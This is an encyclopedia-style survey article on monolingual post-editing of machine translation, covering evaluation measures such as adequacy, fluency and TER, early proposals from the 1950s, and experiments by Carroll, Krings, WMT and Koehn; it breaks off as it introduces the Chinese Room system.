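# Monolingual post-editing: correcting machine translation without access to the source language

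## What monolingual post-editing is and how its results are judged

Monolingual post-editing is the correction of machine-translated text by someone who works from the translation alone. The editor knows the target language (the language translated into) but has no source text (the original) or cannot read it. Normally, post-editing is done by a bilingual editor, who compares the raw output (the unedited machine translation) with the source text and changes the output until the two agree in meaning. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) defines post-editing as a bilingual task, and ISO 18587, the international standard for the work, includes correspondence between source and target content among its objectives. A monolingual editor cannot check that correspondence, but can make the text read properly and infer from context and general knowledge what the original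 author probably meant. Since 2005, researchers have run experiments to find out how often those inferences are correct.

Monolingual post-editing is appealing because it can draw on people who know the subject but not the source language. A professional translator needs both language skill and subject knowledge, and Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, remarks that both may be hard to find, especially in one person. An engineer who knows no Japanese may well follow a badly translated Japanese manual better than a translator who knows no engineering. In 2014, Schwartz and colleagues proposed an arrangement known as triage, in which monolingual editors, ideally subject experts, finish the sentences they can and forward the hardest ones to bilingual translators. Nitzke (2016), in *Monolingual post-editing*, disputes this proposal. She doubts that a subject expert costs less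 than a translator who knows the field, and she objects that forwarding a difficult sentence by itself removes the context a translator may need to get it right.

Saving money has still been a motive, though Krings and Koby, in *Repairing Texts*, challenge the expectation that good machine translation would let organisations cut costs by giving the editing to monolingual staff. In other settings, the realistic alternative is no editing. Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, mention volunteers who correct messages for emergency responders after a disaster, and forum users who edit translated posts. Researchers also remain interested in subject experts. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), sixteen specialists in language technology edited abstracts in their own field, alongside four translators. Many ordinary users are in something like the monolingual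 editor's position. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators, and add that many of them lack the knowledge to judge whether a translation is adequate.

### Three set-ups under one name

Experiments on monolingual post-editing do not all put the editor in the same situation.

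Some researchers withhold the source from people who could have read it. Nitzke gave twelve professional and twelve semi-professional translators German machine translations of English texts to edit without the source. The same people also translated other texts from scratch and edited others with the source in view, so differences between the tasks are hard to attribute to differences between the people. But the translators could still use their knowledge of English. Some translated a puzzling German phrase back into English and looked up the result, in effect searching for the source wording behind the error. Koponen and Salmi used a similar design with Finnish translation students and two English newspaper articles, which Finnish schools had already used to test reading in English.

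Koehn did the reverse and showed his ten participants, students in Edinburgh, the Arabic or Chinese sentence, which they could not read. They might still pick up a numeral, some punctuation or the length of a word. He chose these languages partly because their scripts hide words that an English speaker might otherwise recognise. With a French or Spanish source, the students could have used names and shared vocabulary, and the experiment would have been closer to bilingual editing.

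The situation closest to the practical proposals is one in which the editor neither knows the source language nor sees the source text. The European research project ACCEPT came close to this when volunteers edited English translations of French medical and humanitarian texts. The project described them as native or near-native speakers of English who were "not (necessarily) bilingual", so some may have been able to read French.

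A success rate from one of these situations does not carry over to another. The errors translators make without the source show how much translators depend on it, but not how well a doctor with no French and much more medical knowledge would correct a medical report.

### Fluency and adequacy

A translation can be bad in two ways that have little to do with each other. Fluency is how well it reads in the target language, whatever the source says. Adequacy, which some studies call fidelity, is how fully it conveys the meaning of the source. Suppose that a notice in some other language means:

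*The clinic closes on 14 May for repairs to the roof.*

A language error is a fault that an editor can see in the translation alone. "The clinic on 14 May closing itself for repairs of roof" contains several, but any reader can guess what it means and correct it without seeing the source. A meaning error is a place where the translation differs from the source, whether or not it reads well. If another system translates the same sentence as "The clinic closes on 4 May for repairs to the roof," the date is wrong, but an editor without the source has no reason to change it because the sentence is fluent. Patients who rely on it may go to the clinic on the 14th and find it closed. Nitzke distinguishes superficial mistakes from content mistakes in nearly the same way, and argues that an editor without the source should be blamed only for the superficial ones.

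The distinction also shows how badly monolingual editing fits the translation industry's idea of a cheap, quick job. Guidelines that O’Brien reproduces from TAUS, an industry body, distinguish full post-editing, which aims at the quality of human translation, from light post-editing, which tolerates clumsy style. Even light post-editing requires a semantically correct text with no information added or omitted, and an editor without the source can guarantee little beyond good language.

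Evaluators usually score adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, give the usual wording. For adequacy, a translation conveys all, most, much, little or none of the meaning. For fluency, it is flawless, good, non-native, disfluent or incomprehensible. Judges of adequacy need not know the source language. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, describe American government evaluations from the early 1990s in which eleven English speakers compared each output with an expert's English translation, fragment by fragment. A professional translation used this way is called a reference translation, and most of the studies on monolingual editing use one. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) examines how well people can evaluate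 a translation without the source text.

The scales are less precise than they look. At a 2007 evaluation campaign, two judges gave the same adequacy score 38% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. That is a kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One reason, according to Denkowski and Lavie, is that it's hard to decide whether a long sentence that is right except for a missing "not" conveys most of the meaning or none. They also note that fluency and adequacy scores tend to rise and fall together, because people struggle to extract any meaning from badly broken text. That was a fair description of the output of the time, but it has little bearing on text that reads well and is wrong.

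### Kinds of system and their typical errors

How much a monolingual editor can repair depends on the kind of error in front of them, and this has changed with the technology.

Rule-based systems, the oldest kind, use dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists write by hand. They tend to leave unknown words untranslated, choose the wrong sense of a word and translate idioms word for word. In Koponen and Salmi's material, such a system turned a "proper name" for a new insect species into the grammatical term "proper noun" in an otherwise nearly correct sentence.

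Statistical systems, dominant from about 2005 to 2016, split the source sentence into short runs of words, look up likely translations of each run in a large collection of translated texts, and assemble the pieces using a model of the target language. The pieces often do not fit together, so word endings disagree, small words go missing, and it becomes unclear who did what to whom. In the same sentence about the insects, the statistical system made eleven errors instead of three, including a phrase that amounts to "give his new our friend proper name".

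Neural systems, dominant since about 2016 and now often large language models, also learn from translated texts, but they produce each word based on the whole source sentence and the words already written. Their output is usually fluent. It still contains errors of meaning, but there is less broken grammar around them to alert an editor.

### Scoring the edited text

The simplest way to judge an edited sentence is to mark it right or wrong. Koehn's judges passed a sentence only if it was "a fluent translation that contains the same meaning in the document context". He had no bilingual judges, so they worked from a reference translation with two sentences of context on either side. The test is severe. Professional translations of the same news stories passed only 61% of the time for Arabic and 66% for Chinese. Some of the failures were real mistakes, such as changing 243 millimetres of rain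 to 243 centimetres. Others are hard to explain. All three judges who saw the headline "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead" rejected it, where the reference had torrential rains that "hit" the region. Monolingual editors' scores on this test should therefore be compared with the professional scores rather than with 100%.

A 2009 evaluation campaign used much the same test on a larger scale. According to its data description, *Shared Task*, an editor could correct a sentence, mark it as too bad to edit, or mark it as needing no change. A judge then decided whether each edited version was a fully fluent equivalent of the reference.

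Koponen and Salmi asked two yes-or-no questions about every sentence, one about meaning and one about language, because a single verdict would not show why a sentence failed. Of the sentences that their students edited, 49.8% had the right meaning, but only 29.5% were also free of language errors. If the sentences that students left alone or marked as unintelligible are included, the share with the right meaning drops to about 40% by the paper's own counts. Koponen and Salmi, both experienced in professional translation from English, agreed at first on only 65 to 70% of sentences and settled the rest by discussion.

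Other studies compare the edited version with the raw output and rate it as better, equal or worse. Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2013 for fluency, comprehensibility and fidelity. The comparison helps someone decide whether to edit at all, but a sentence rated better than the raw output may still be wrong.

### Why a low edit count does not show that a text is right

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores. BLEU, long the most common, counts how many short runs of words in a translation also occur in one or more reference translations. More overlap gives a higher score. BLEU is only a rough guide to quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

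TER, the translation edit rate, is closer to what an editor does. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

TER = smallest number of edits that turns the output into a reference ÷ average number of words in the references

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of consecutive words, and every edit counts equally. In one example, the reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" and the system's version begins "This week the Saudis denied information". Matching the reference takes one move, two replacements and the insertion of "American". These four edits, divided by the reference's thirteen words, give a rate of 31%, although the system's sentence is fluent and the only meaning it lacks is "American".

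To avoid penalizing good paraphrases, Snover and colleagues had people make as few changes as they could to the output so that it was fluent and meant the same as the references. They then counted the edits between the output and this new version. The average edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%. The researchers chose monolingual English speakers as editors because they were cheaper and easier to find than bilinguals. But the editors could learn what the source meant from four English reference translations, so they were not doing monolingual post-editing in the sense used here.

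Besides overstating the harm in a paraphrase, TER can understate the harm in a small change. Denkowski and Lavie point out that reversing a sentence's meaning often takes only one edit, inserting or deleting a "not". In the clinic notice example, ranking by TER would put the version with the wrong date, which misleads the reader, above the garbled one. The garbled version needs five edits to match the eleven words of the correct one (not counting the full stop), a TER of 45%, while the version with the wrong date needs one, a TER of 9%.

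Those figures at least come from a comparison with a correct translation. When an editor works without one, the number of changes reflects only the errors they noticed or suspected. Someone who reads "The clinic closes on 4 May for repairs to the roof" has no reason to change it, so the edit count is zero, as it would be for a perfect translation.

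## 1950 to 2001: early plans for editors who know only the target language

The people who first planned machine translation expected the editor to know only one language. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel held the first full-time post in the field, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Few scientists or translators could read technical Russian or German well, and in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) wrote that the resulting backlog might be costing research millions of dollars a year. He argued that because expert translators were scarce, the person working with the machine should need to know only the source language or only the target language. He called a person who prepares the source text for the machine a pre-editor, and a person who works on the output a post-editor.

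The word "post-editor" therefore first meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. In the August 1954 issue of *Mechanical Translation*, the field's first journal, the MIT researcher Victor Yngve defined a post-editor as someone skilled in the output language who "may be entirely ignorant of the input language". An editor who knew both languages was a special case, the "bilingual post-editor". Yngve accepted that a bilingual editor or an expert in the subject would do the job better. He also thought that scientists who only wanted to skim foreign papers might post-edit for themselves, and that schools might teach this skill in place of some foreign-language reading.

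### Before the machine or after it

These researchers imagined machines that would look up each word in a dictionary and print its equivalents. Most words have several equivalents, so a person had to choose among them. Erwin Reifler, a professor of Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed in a paper that this person work on the source text. The bibliography in *Mechanical Translation* (1954) dates the paper to 10 January 1950. In Bar-Hillel's example, the German word *Hahn* can mean a cock, the hammer of a gun or a water tap. A German pre-editor who knows no English sees three options, labelled in German "animal", "gun" and "water", and marks the word with a 2 to choose "gun". The machine then prints "hammer".

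Reifler's reason was that the pre-editor reads an ordinary text in a familiar language, while the post-editor reads strings of alternatives. Reifler (1952) wrote in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation* that post-editors need the context to choose correctly, but cannot fully understand it until they have made some correct choices.

The pre-editor has a difficulty too, because the distinctions that matter depend on the other language. Reifler (1952), in *Mechanical Translation with a Pre-Editor and Writing for Mechanical Translation*, a paper for the field's first conference, held at MIT that June, gives the example of translating "he is an ass" into Chinese. Someone must know whether the Chinese word for the animal also serves as an insult. An English speaker with no Chinese cannot know that, so somebody who knows both languages must already have put the distinction into the dictionary.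 By then Reifler thought that his earlier schemes would "remain academic" because they left too much of the work to people. His ideal, which he considered unattainable, was "a monoglot on each side of the assembly line", with the one at the input merely keying in the characters of a language he need not understand. He kept open a compromise in which a pre-editor would mark some of the grammar and a post-editor would resolve the ambiguities the machine left.

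Bar-Hillel had more faith in the post-editor. He admitted that the task looked hopeless, since a 25-word German sentence has 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible English versions if each word has only two English equivalents. But Abraham Kaplan of the Rand Corporation had found that one or two words on either side of an ambiguous word settle its meaning almost as well as the whole sentence does. Bar-Hillel inferred from this that an editor could usually choose a word by looking at its neighbours. He printed a specimen in which the reader picks one expression from each column. In a sentence about an electron microscope, the column after "optical" lists "capacity", "efficiency", "ability to perform" and "productive power", and most readers would choose quickly.

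The specimen came from a hypothetical machine that had resolved the grammar and put the words into English order. No machine could do that in 1951. Bar-Hillel also did not think that an editor could fill in words missing from the dictionary. A dictionary of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90% of an average German text, and many people assumed that an intelligent reader could guess the rest. He replied that the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to predict and carry the most information. He would leave this "remainder" to a bilingual. A bilingual chemist with several monolingual associates might deal with fifty Russian papers in the time it would take to translate one alone.

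Schwartz and colleagues proposed a similar triage in 2014, but theirs requires monolingual editors to recognise for themselves which sentences they cannot correct. In Bar-Hillel's plan, the gaps would be visible because the remainder consisted of words and constructions that the machine could not handle.

*Looking back to 1952* (Hutchins, 1997) describes a conference paper on idioms in which Bar-Hillel also saw that problem. The German *es gibt eine Puppe* means "there is a doll", but literally it is "it gives a doll". If the dictionary simply lists "there" as another meaning of *es* and "is" as another meaning of *gibt*, the machine will also offer "she is a doll", which is good English but wrong. Bar-Hillel feared gibberish less than translations that "make sense but the wrong sense", because the post-editor could not detect them. Yet he also maintained that the post-editor "need not understand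 the source language!"

Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, calls that last assumption mistaken because good post-editing requires someone who can check the original. He also writes that mistranslations which make sense have proved less dangerous in practice than people imagined. The two judgements are compatible if he was thinking of mostly bilingual post-editing, since an editor with the source text can catch an error such as "she is a doll". They give little reason to expect that an editor without the source text would catch it.

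### Specialists reading word-by-word Russian

Victor Oswald, a Germanist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that the argument over pre-editors and post-editors overlooked the main qualification. In a passage that Reifler quotes, he wrote that the editor needed "an intimate knowledge of the field" of the text. He expected little accurate help from a single monolingual post-editor, or even a bilingual one. Oswald himself studied the vocabulary of German brain surgery.

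James Perry, then also at MIT, tried this in 1952 without a machine. *Translation of Russian Technical Literature by Machine* (Perry, 1955) describes how an assistant copied each word of a Russian paragraph onto a numbered slip and shuffled the slips. Perry then translated the words one at a time, so that he could not use the context, and put the slips back in order. He noted whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, but ignored most grammatical endings, including those that mark plurals and the relation of one noun to another. Two of his assistants, neither of whom knew Russian, turned the result into readable English. Patricia Fergus had training in physics and Anna Reid in chemistry.

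The editors did well, considering the material they had. Reid's paragraph about making sugar from cellulose correctly reports the heating under pressure, the 0.1% sulphuric acid and the second process using cold hydrochloric acid. Perry called the degree of insight "astonishing". But he had only three short samples, which he judged himself against his own translation. He did not score them or give the same text to readers without a scientific background.

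Fergus wrote that mechanical action can polarise certain crystals, "a number of which" have no centre of symmetry. The Russian refers to crystals from the group that has none, because *число*, which usually means "number", here meant "group". Her English sentence looks correct, and general training in physics did not help, although a crystallographer would know that the effect occurs only in crystals without such a centre. Reid's paragraph ends with a solid product "used as a food material", but Perry's translation has "feed stuff", which is for animals. Perry discussed the crystals and mentioned similar misunderstandings elsewhere, but held that they did not undermine his conclusion. That is reasonable for his main purpose, which was to decide which papers deserved a proper translation. Someone who wanted to use the information would need a translator, as he acknowledged.

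At Harvard, Anthony Oettinger designed an automatic dictionary that relied on specialist readers. *A Study for the Design of an Automatic Dictionary* (Oettinger, 1954) proposed storing nearly five thousand Russian words from a single field, such as electronics, on a magnetic drum with their most common English equivalents. Where a word had several equivalents, the machine could type them all for the reader to choose from. Oettinger assumed that experts would use their own knowledge to supply the connections that the machine left out. He quoted the German diplomatic interpreter Paul Schmidt, who thought that a bilingual layman could never translate a chemistry professor's remarks, but that a chemistry student who had studied foreign languages in some depth could make himself understood to a foreign chemist.

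Unlike Schmidt's student, who had studied foreign languages, Oettinger's readers needed no Russian. At the very least, he expected them to sort articles into three groups: those that told them enough, those clear enough to be dismissed as irrelevant, and those that looked important but needed a full translation. People who knew no Russian interpreted samples of the word-by-word output, and he concluded from his experiments that specialists could use such translations directly to extract useful information. Turning the rough text into a translation that other people can rely on is harder, because those readers will no longer see the alternatives and broken grammar that gave the specialist reason to be careful.

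### Carroll's comparison of raters with and without Russian

In 1966 an American government advisory committee known as ALPAC published a sceptical report on machine translation. One appendix, which according to Hutchins (1996) had as much impact as the report itself, compared how people who knew Russian and people who did not judged translations. Neither group edited them. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, took six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by human translators and three by machine, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages.

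John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, recruited eighteen raters who knew no Russian and eighteen who read it well. The first group were Harvard science students with high scores in verbal ability. The second were mostly graduate students or teachers of Russian, along with several professional translators. Each rater saw only one of the six versions of each sentence, in random order and out of context, and three raters from each group judged each version.

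Raters first scored the translation's intelligibility from 1, "hopelessly unintelligible", to 9, "perfectly clear and intelligible". Carroll measured fidelity indirectly, on a scale of "informativeness". After reading the translation, raters saw the correct text and scored how much it added. A 9 meant that the correct text completely changed or reversed the meaning, a 1 that it added nothing, and a 0 that the translation contained more than the original. A high informativeness score therefore indicated low fidelity. Raters who read Russian compared the translation with the Russian sentence. The others compared it with a careful English version by two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages, which later researchers would call a reference translation.

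The students without Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On both scales, each group rated every human translation clearly better than every machine translation. The readers who knew Russian were slightly more generous and slightly slower. The students agreed with one another somewhat more, and Carroll was inclined to trust their ratings more, partly because the students resembled the people who would use translations.

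This agreement holds for averages, but it could fail for a single sentence. In a longer article with the same title, Carroll printed the ratings for six versions of a sentence that should read "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton". Three of the versions show the agreement failing. Each figure is the mean of three raters' scores.

| Version | Intelligibility: without Russian / with Russian | Informativeness of the correct text: without Russian / with Russian |
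|---|---|---|
| Published human translation: "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 / 7.67 | 5.67 / 4.33 |
| Machine: "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine" | 7.00 / 8.00 | 2.00 / 2.33 |
| Early machine: "However it far/far not each machine is called", then a choice between "automatic" and "slot mach." | 2.67 / 6.00 | 7.33 / 2.33 |

The published translation reads well, but it means that no machine is an automaton, while the Russian means only that some machines are not. The students discovered the error when they saw the correct text. A monolingual editor, who never sees that text, would probably leave the sentence alone and spend time tidying the first machine version, which already had the right meaning. Knowing Russian helped in a different way with the early machine's version. It was close to nonsense to the students, but the Russian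 readers could recognise the original sentence from the garbled English. Carroll had told them to use whatever they knew of the language to work out the meaning.

Across whole translations, intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated. Carroll concluded that, for practical purposes, evaluators could simply ask intelligent readers how intelligible the sentences were. Where a translator or program might be especially prone to infidelity, he advised collecting both ratings and looking for cases where they diverged. Intelligibility ratings were enough because the machine translations of the 1960s were hard to read as well as inaccurate.

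### Krings and the claim about costs

Hans Krings addressed editing without the source text in his 1994 German postdoctoral thesis, published in English as *Repairing Texts* in 2001. The early planners had wanted monolingual editors because bilinguals were scarce. Krings and Koby challenge a different argument, that monolingual staff would save money.

Krings had some groups of translators edit machine translations with the source text and others without it. He studied how they worked using think-aloud protocols, which are records of what people say when asked to voice their thoughts during a task. An unchanged sentence in the finished text may mean that the editor was satisfied, suspected an error but could not identify it, or gave up. A think-aloud record can help distinguish these cases. The method has known drawbacks, since talking may change how people work and much of what they do may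 go unspoken.

Krings meant to find trends and develop hypotheses for later research. Jakobsen, reviewing the English edition, praised his original hypotheses and systematic method. Krings's study is also limited as evidence about costs because its participants, like Nitzke's, were translators, who know how translations go wrong even without seeing the source text. The claim about savings concerned staff without that training, and testing it would require having such staff do the editing.

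## 2005 to 2011: the first measured trials, on statistical translation

By 2005, statistical systems could produce whole English sentences, though many were broken, and researchers began giving these sentences to people who knew no Arabic or Chinese to correct, and measuring the results. An early trial was an entry to the annual evaluation of translation systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* (Callison-Burch, 2005) describes how Linear B, an Edinburgh company, had English speakers who knew no Arabic produce translations of 100 newswire articles. For some articles, they edited the output of the University of Edinburgh's statistical system. For the others, they assembled each sentence from a chart of the most probable English translations of each Arabic phrase, then tidied the result. They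 could see the whole article, which let them use one sentence to make sense of another, and they could look up untranslated names with Google.

The system translated one article's headline as "The Group Include Blue Whiting by the Assassination of the Council Governorate". "Blue Whiting", a kind of fish, was a mistranslation of the name of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq. The editor complained that the phrase was impossible to decipher, but after switching from plain editing to the chart, produced an intelligible report that Zarqawi's group had claimed responsibility for killing the head of a provincial assembly.

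Editing could also introduce mistakes. The automatic translation of a report from 1 December 2004 correctly described Cyprus as belonging to the European Union "since the beginning of May". The editor wrote that it joined "on the first of May last year", which is a year too early. The dateline may have misled the editor. The system had translated it as 12 January, and the edited article has "1-12", which can mean either date. An editor who thought the report came from January 2005 would have had good reason to write "last year".

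The edited entry scored 0.43 on BLEU, the automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, and the Edinburgh system whose output the editors corrected scored 0.397 (NIST, 2005). Five automatic systems scored higher than the edited entry. NIST warned against direct comparison, because the editors had used a search engine and knew about events after the cut-off date for the systems' training data. But the edited entry came first when human judges rated adequacy and fluency, and Callison-Burch and colleagues made it a central example in their 2006 criticism of BLEU. In one sentence, the system that came second on BLEU had Iran saying something unclear about "Kharazi's statements to the conference". In the edited version, Iran announced that Kharrazi, the foreign minister, "will not attend the conference", and in the reference translation he boycotts it. The two judges gave the edited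 sentence 5 and 4 for adequacy, and the automatic one 3 and 2.

Koehn later wrote that these translations were "not properly evaluated". This is a little harsh, since human judges had ranked the entry first, but the published scores combine the results of both ways of working, so they cannot show whether using the chart was worth the effort. The chart's users found it slow but felt more confident in the result.

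### Editing as a test of the raw output

Callison-Burch and Koehn next used this kind of editing to evaluate translation systems. They helped run WMT, an annual workshop for which research groups translate the same news articles between English and other European languages. In *Findings of the 2009 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2009) report that workshop participants, volunteers and a few paid helpers edited more than 8,600 sentences without seeing the source text or a reference translation. Judges then checked each edited sentence against the reference.

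Koehn (2012), in *Computer Aided Translation*, explains the reasoning with an example. A system produces "The girl goes the room". One person, who has only this output, changes it to "The girl goes into the room". A second person, who has the reference "The girl enters the room", accepts the edited version. The output must have carried the meaning, since the first person recovered it from there. Asking the second person to rate the raw output would be a weaker test, because people who already know the meaning can easily find it in a sentence that would baffle an ordinary reader. With editing, one person has to commit to an interpretation before another judges it. For Koehn, this separation arguably made the method better than ordinary adequacy ratings.

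The judges' verdicts were also fairly consistent. In 2009, judges agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.55, well above the kappa for the 2007 adequacy scores.

But the test measures the editor along with the system, because a careless editor can spoil a clear sentence and a well-informed one can correct a sentence that conveyed very little. As a check, the organisers also had people edit human reference translations, mixed in with the machine output. Judges accepted between 69% and 98% of these, depending on the language pair. The lowest rate was for English into Spanish, where almost a third of the sentences failed even though the editor had started from a human translation.

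With the best machine systems, judges accepted about half the sentences translated from English into French, German or Spanish, and from French or German into English. They accepted about 40% from Spanish into English, 30% from English into Czech, and 20% from Czech or Hungarian into English. With the weakest German–English system, they accepted 3%. These figures include sentences that the editors left unchanged, and count those they gave up on as failures.

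A screen from the judging task shows how much versions of the same French sentence could differ. The sentence predicts that demand for raw materials, including oil, will slow as the economy weakens. One version conveys almost exactly that, while another reads "the first matters affected, oil included, should slow down themselves". The French for raw materials is *matières premières*, literally "first matters", so anyone with some French could have worked out the mistake. Some of the editors presumably could read the source languages, since many built translation systems for a living and the organisers only hid the source text. The scores may therefore be somewhat higher than people with no knowledge of the language would have achieved.

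In 2009 the editors saw each sentence alone, which made the work harder than it would be in practice. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), in *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, describe a repeat in which editors saw five consecutive sentences from the same article. One article begins with hoteliers worrying about a shortage of snow. The next sentence mentions "deserted tracks" and the "exploitants of skilift". These phrases would be puzzling alone, but after that opening they clearly mean empty ski slopes and the people who run the lifts. Judges accepted 83% to 100% of the edited human translations in the repeat. That fits the idea that context helps, although the articles and many of the editors had also changed.

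Acceptance rates for individual systems in 2010 ranged from 7% to 80%, but the extremes come from small samples. The 7% is one sentence out of fifteen, and one of the two 80% rates is eight out of ten. The organisers called the method experimental in both years. In 2009 they also compared its ranking of the systems with the ranking from their main test, in which people ranked several translations of a sentence by quality. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the correlation was 0.94 for English–Czech, 0.02 for English–French and −0.6 for English–Spanish. The editing task is better evidence of roughly how much a reader could recover from the output of the time than of which system was best.

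### Koehn's ten students

Koehn's experiment, published in 2010, focused more on the editors. His ten students each worked on eight news stories of 6 to 11 sentences, four from Chinese and four from Arabic. For half the stories, they only edited the machine translation. For the other half, they had a display, much like Linear B's chart, that listed up to ten English translations for each word or phrase in order of probability. The program also suggested how to continue a sentence as the student typed.

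With plain editing, the judges accepted 35% of the students' translations from Arabic and 26% of those from Chinese. With the options, they accepted 34% and 30%. The professionals' rates were 61% and 66%. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a figure might vary by chance, are plus or minus 4 points for the students and 6 for the professionals, so chance is unlikely to explain the professionals' lead. The students worked at around 500 words an hour, which Koehn compares to the lower end of professional speed.

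The averages hide large differences between the stories. The table gives the percentage of sentences the judges accepted in each story, with confidence intervals.

| Story | Professionals | Plain editing | With options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: nuclear inspectors for North Korea | 76 ± 16 | 32 ± 13 | 40 ± 13 |
| Chinese: deadly rains in western India | 70 ± 10 | 39 ± 8 | 33 ± 9 |
| Chinese: genes and irregular heartbeat | 61 ± 12 | 19 ± 8 | 17 ± 7 |
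| Chinese: an American goalkeeper's last tournament | 64 ± 11 | 12 ± 6 | 36 ± 9 |
| Arabic: arrests and a suspicious car in Britain | 60 ± 14 | 10 ± 6 | 13 ± 7 |
| Arabic: a United Nations report on the Sahara | 57 ± 13 | 34 ± 9 | 43 ± 9 |
| Arabic: calls for Pakistan's president to resign | 72 ± 10 | 45 ± 8 | 36 ± 9 |
| Arabic: Iraqi forces and security | 50 ± 13 | 45 ± 10 | 39 ± 10 |

Koehn concluded that the options helped with Chinese, but the gain comes entirely from the story about the goalkeeper, where the score tripled. Weighted by number of sentences, the other three Chinese stories averaged about 31% with plain editing and 30% with the options. Showing alternatives may well be useful when the machine's first choice makes no sense, as often happened in that story, but one story is weak evidence of a general benefit. The results also show no clear pattern by sentence length. With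 the options, the score rose from 17% to 33% on Chinese sentences of more than thirty words, but fell from 48% to 21% on those of fifteen words or fewer.

The students often couldn't correct an error because the translation lacked the information they needed. In the story about North Korea, the Chinese text quotes Johndroe, a White House spokesman. Foreign names in Chinese are written in characters chosen for their sound, but the system had translated one of these by its meaning, which gave "Strong zhuo". Some students kept that, and others changed it to "Qiang Zhuo". Neither group could have recovered the name Johndroe from what was on the screen. "Qiang Zhuo" is arguably worse, because it looks like the name of a Chinese official and a later reader would have no reason to question it.

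Elsewhere the machine translation contained the necessary information but confused how its parts were related. In the reference translation of one sentence from the football story, the next match, against Colombia, will probably be the last in the America's Cup for both the US team and its goalkeeper, Kasey Keller. The machine translation starts with "The colombian team for the match" and ends with "kai in the americas cup final performance". One student decided that Colombia and the United States would both end up in the cup "as the final performance". Another worked out that "kai" was Keller and that the game against Colombia would be the last for him and his team. Several others made different mistakes. The students all worked from the same words, so their results probably differed because of some combination of football knowledge, command of English and patience.

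Subject knowledge could even give a student an advantage over a professional. In an example from Koehn's 2012 lecture, about a German football club's relegation, the professional called the club "Munchen-Gladbach", while a student knew it as Mönchengladbach. In another example, the machine translation of a sentence about a genetic study links a gene to "the improvement in people with prostate cancer risk" and to a lower risk of diabetes. The student's version says that the gene increases the risk of prostate cancer and reduces the risk of diabetes, an interpretation that Koehn credits to the rest of the article.

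Numbers caused trouble for both students and professionals. The system translated the figure for rainfall in India badly, and some students had problems with it. One professional gave it in centimetres instead of millimetres, despite having the Chinese text. Almost two and a half metres of rain in two days should have made anyone suspicious, but noticing the error would not have given a student the right number.

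Some failures had nothing to do with the missing source text. "The western region of india heavy rain killed 43 people" contains all the facts, but the student who edited it did not finish turning it into English. Koehn thinks differences in thoroughness explain much of the variation among the students. Other machine output was so muddled that editing it produced invented content. In the reference translation of one passage, the US team is made up of "young guards" and Keller cannot win a match single-handed. The machine translation had "it's even a fist", which a student turned into a fight with "four young guards at the beginning of their careers".

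### Can a good monolingual editor match a professional?

Koehn suggested that a monolingual translator who writes well and understands the subject "may be as good as a professional bilingual translator". His evidence was that three of the ten students scored 48%, 50% and 50% on Arabic, and one of the professionals scored 49%.

The other two professionals who translated the Arabic stories both scored 67%, so the three students had matched only the weakest of the three professionals. Even that is uncertain, with intervals of about ten points either way. Choosing the best three of ten students after seeing the results also overstates their ability, because part of any high score on 34 sentences is luck. Six of the ten scored below 30%. On Chinese, the professionals scored 65%, 67% and 67%, while the best student scored 50% and the next best 37%. The student who scored 50% was also among the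 top three on Arabic and was the one who got the Keller sentence right, so this student was probably a very able editor and not just lucky.

The closest result for a whole story was on Iraqi forces, where plain editing scored 45% and the professionals 50%. The gap was small as much because the professionals had their lowest score of any story as because the students did well.

Equal scores might also hide a difference in reliability. Two translators could both score 50% even if one were much safer to rely on, because Koehn's yes-or-no standard, as Koponen and Salmi objected, does not distinguish faults of language from faults of meaning. Judges rejected a professional translator's reasonable headline about the Indian rains, which would have done a reader no harm, whereas a student's version that named a White House spokesman as Qiang Zhuo would have told the reader something false.

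The case that subject knowledge helps is plausible but indirect, since it rests on examples and on differences between stories. Koehn did not report testing what the students knew about football or genetics, and the quality of the machine translation also varied between stories. The experiment does show that editors differ a great deal, and an organisation that recruited ten people like these would have needed a way to identify the one who could do the job.

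### Giving the editor information about the source

A program might extract some of the missing information from the source text for an editor who cannot read the language. Albrecht, Hwa and Marai (2009) built a system for this at the University of Pittsburgh, described in *Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users*. They called it The Chinese Room, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

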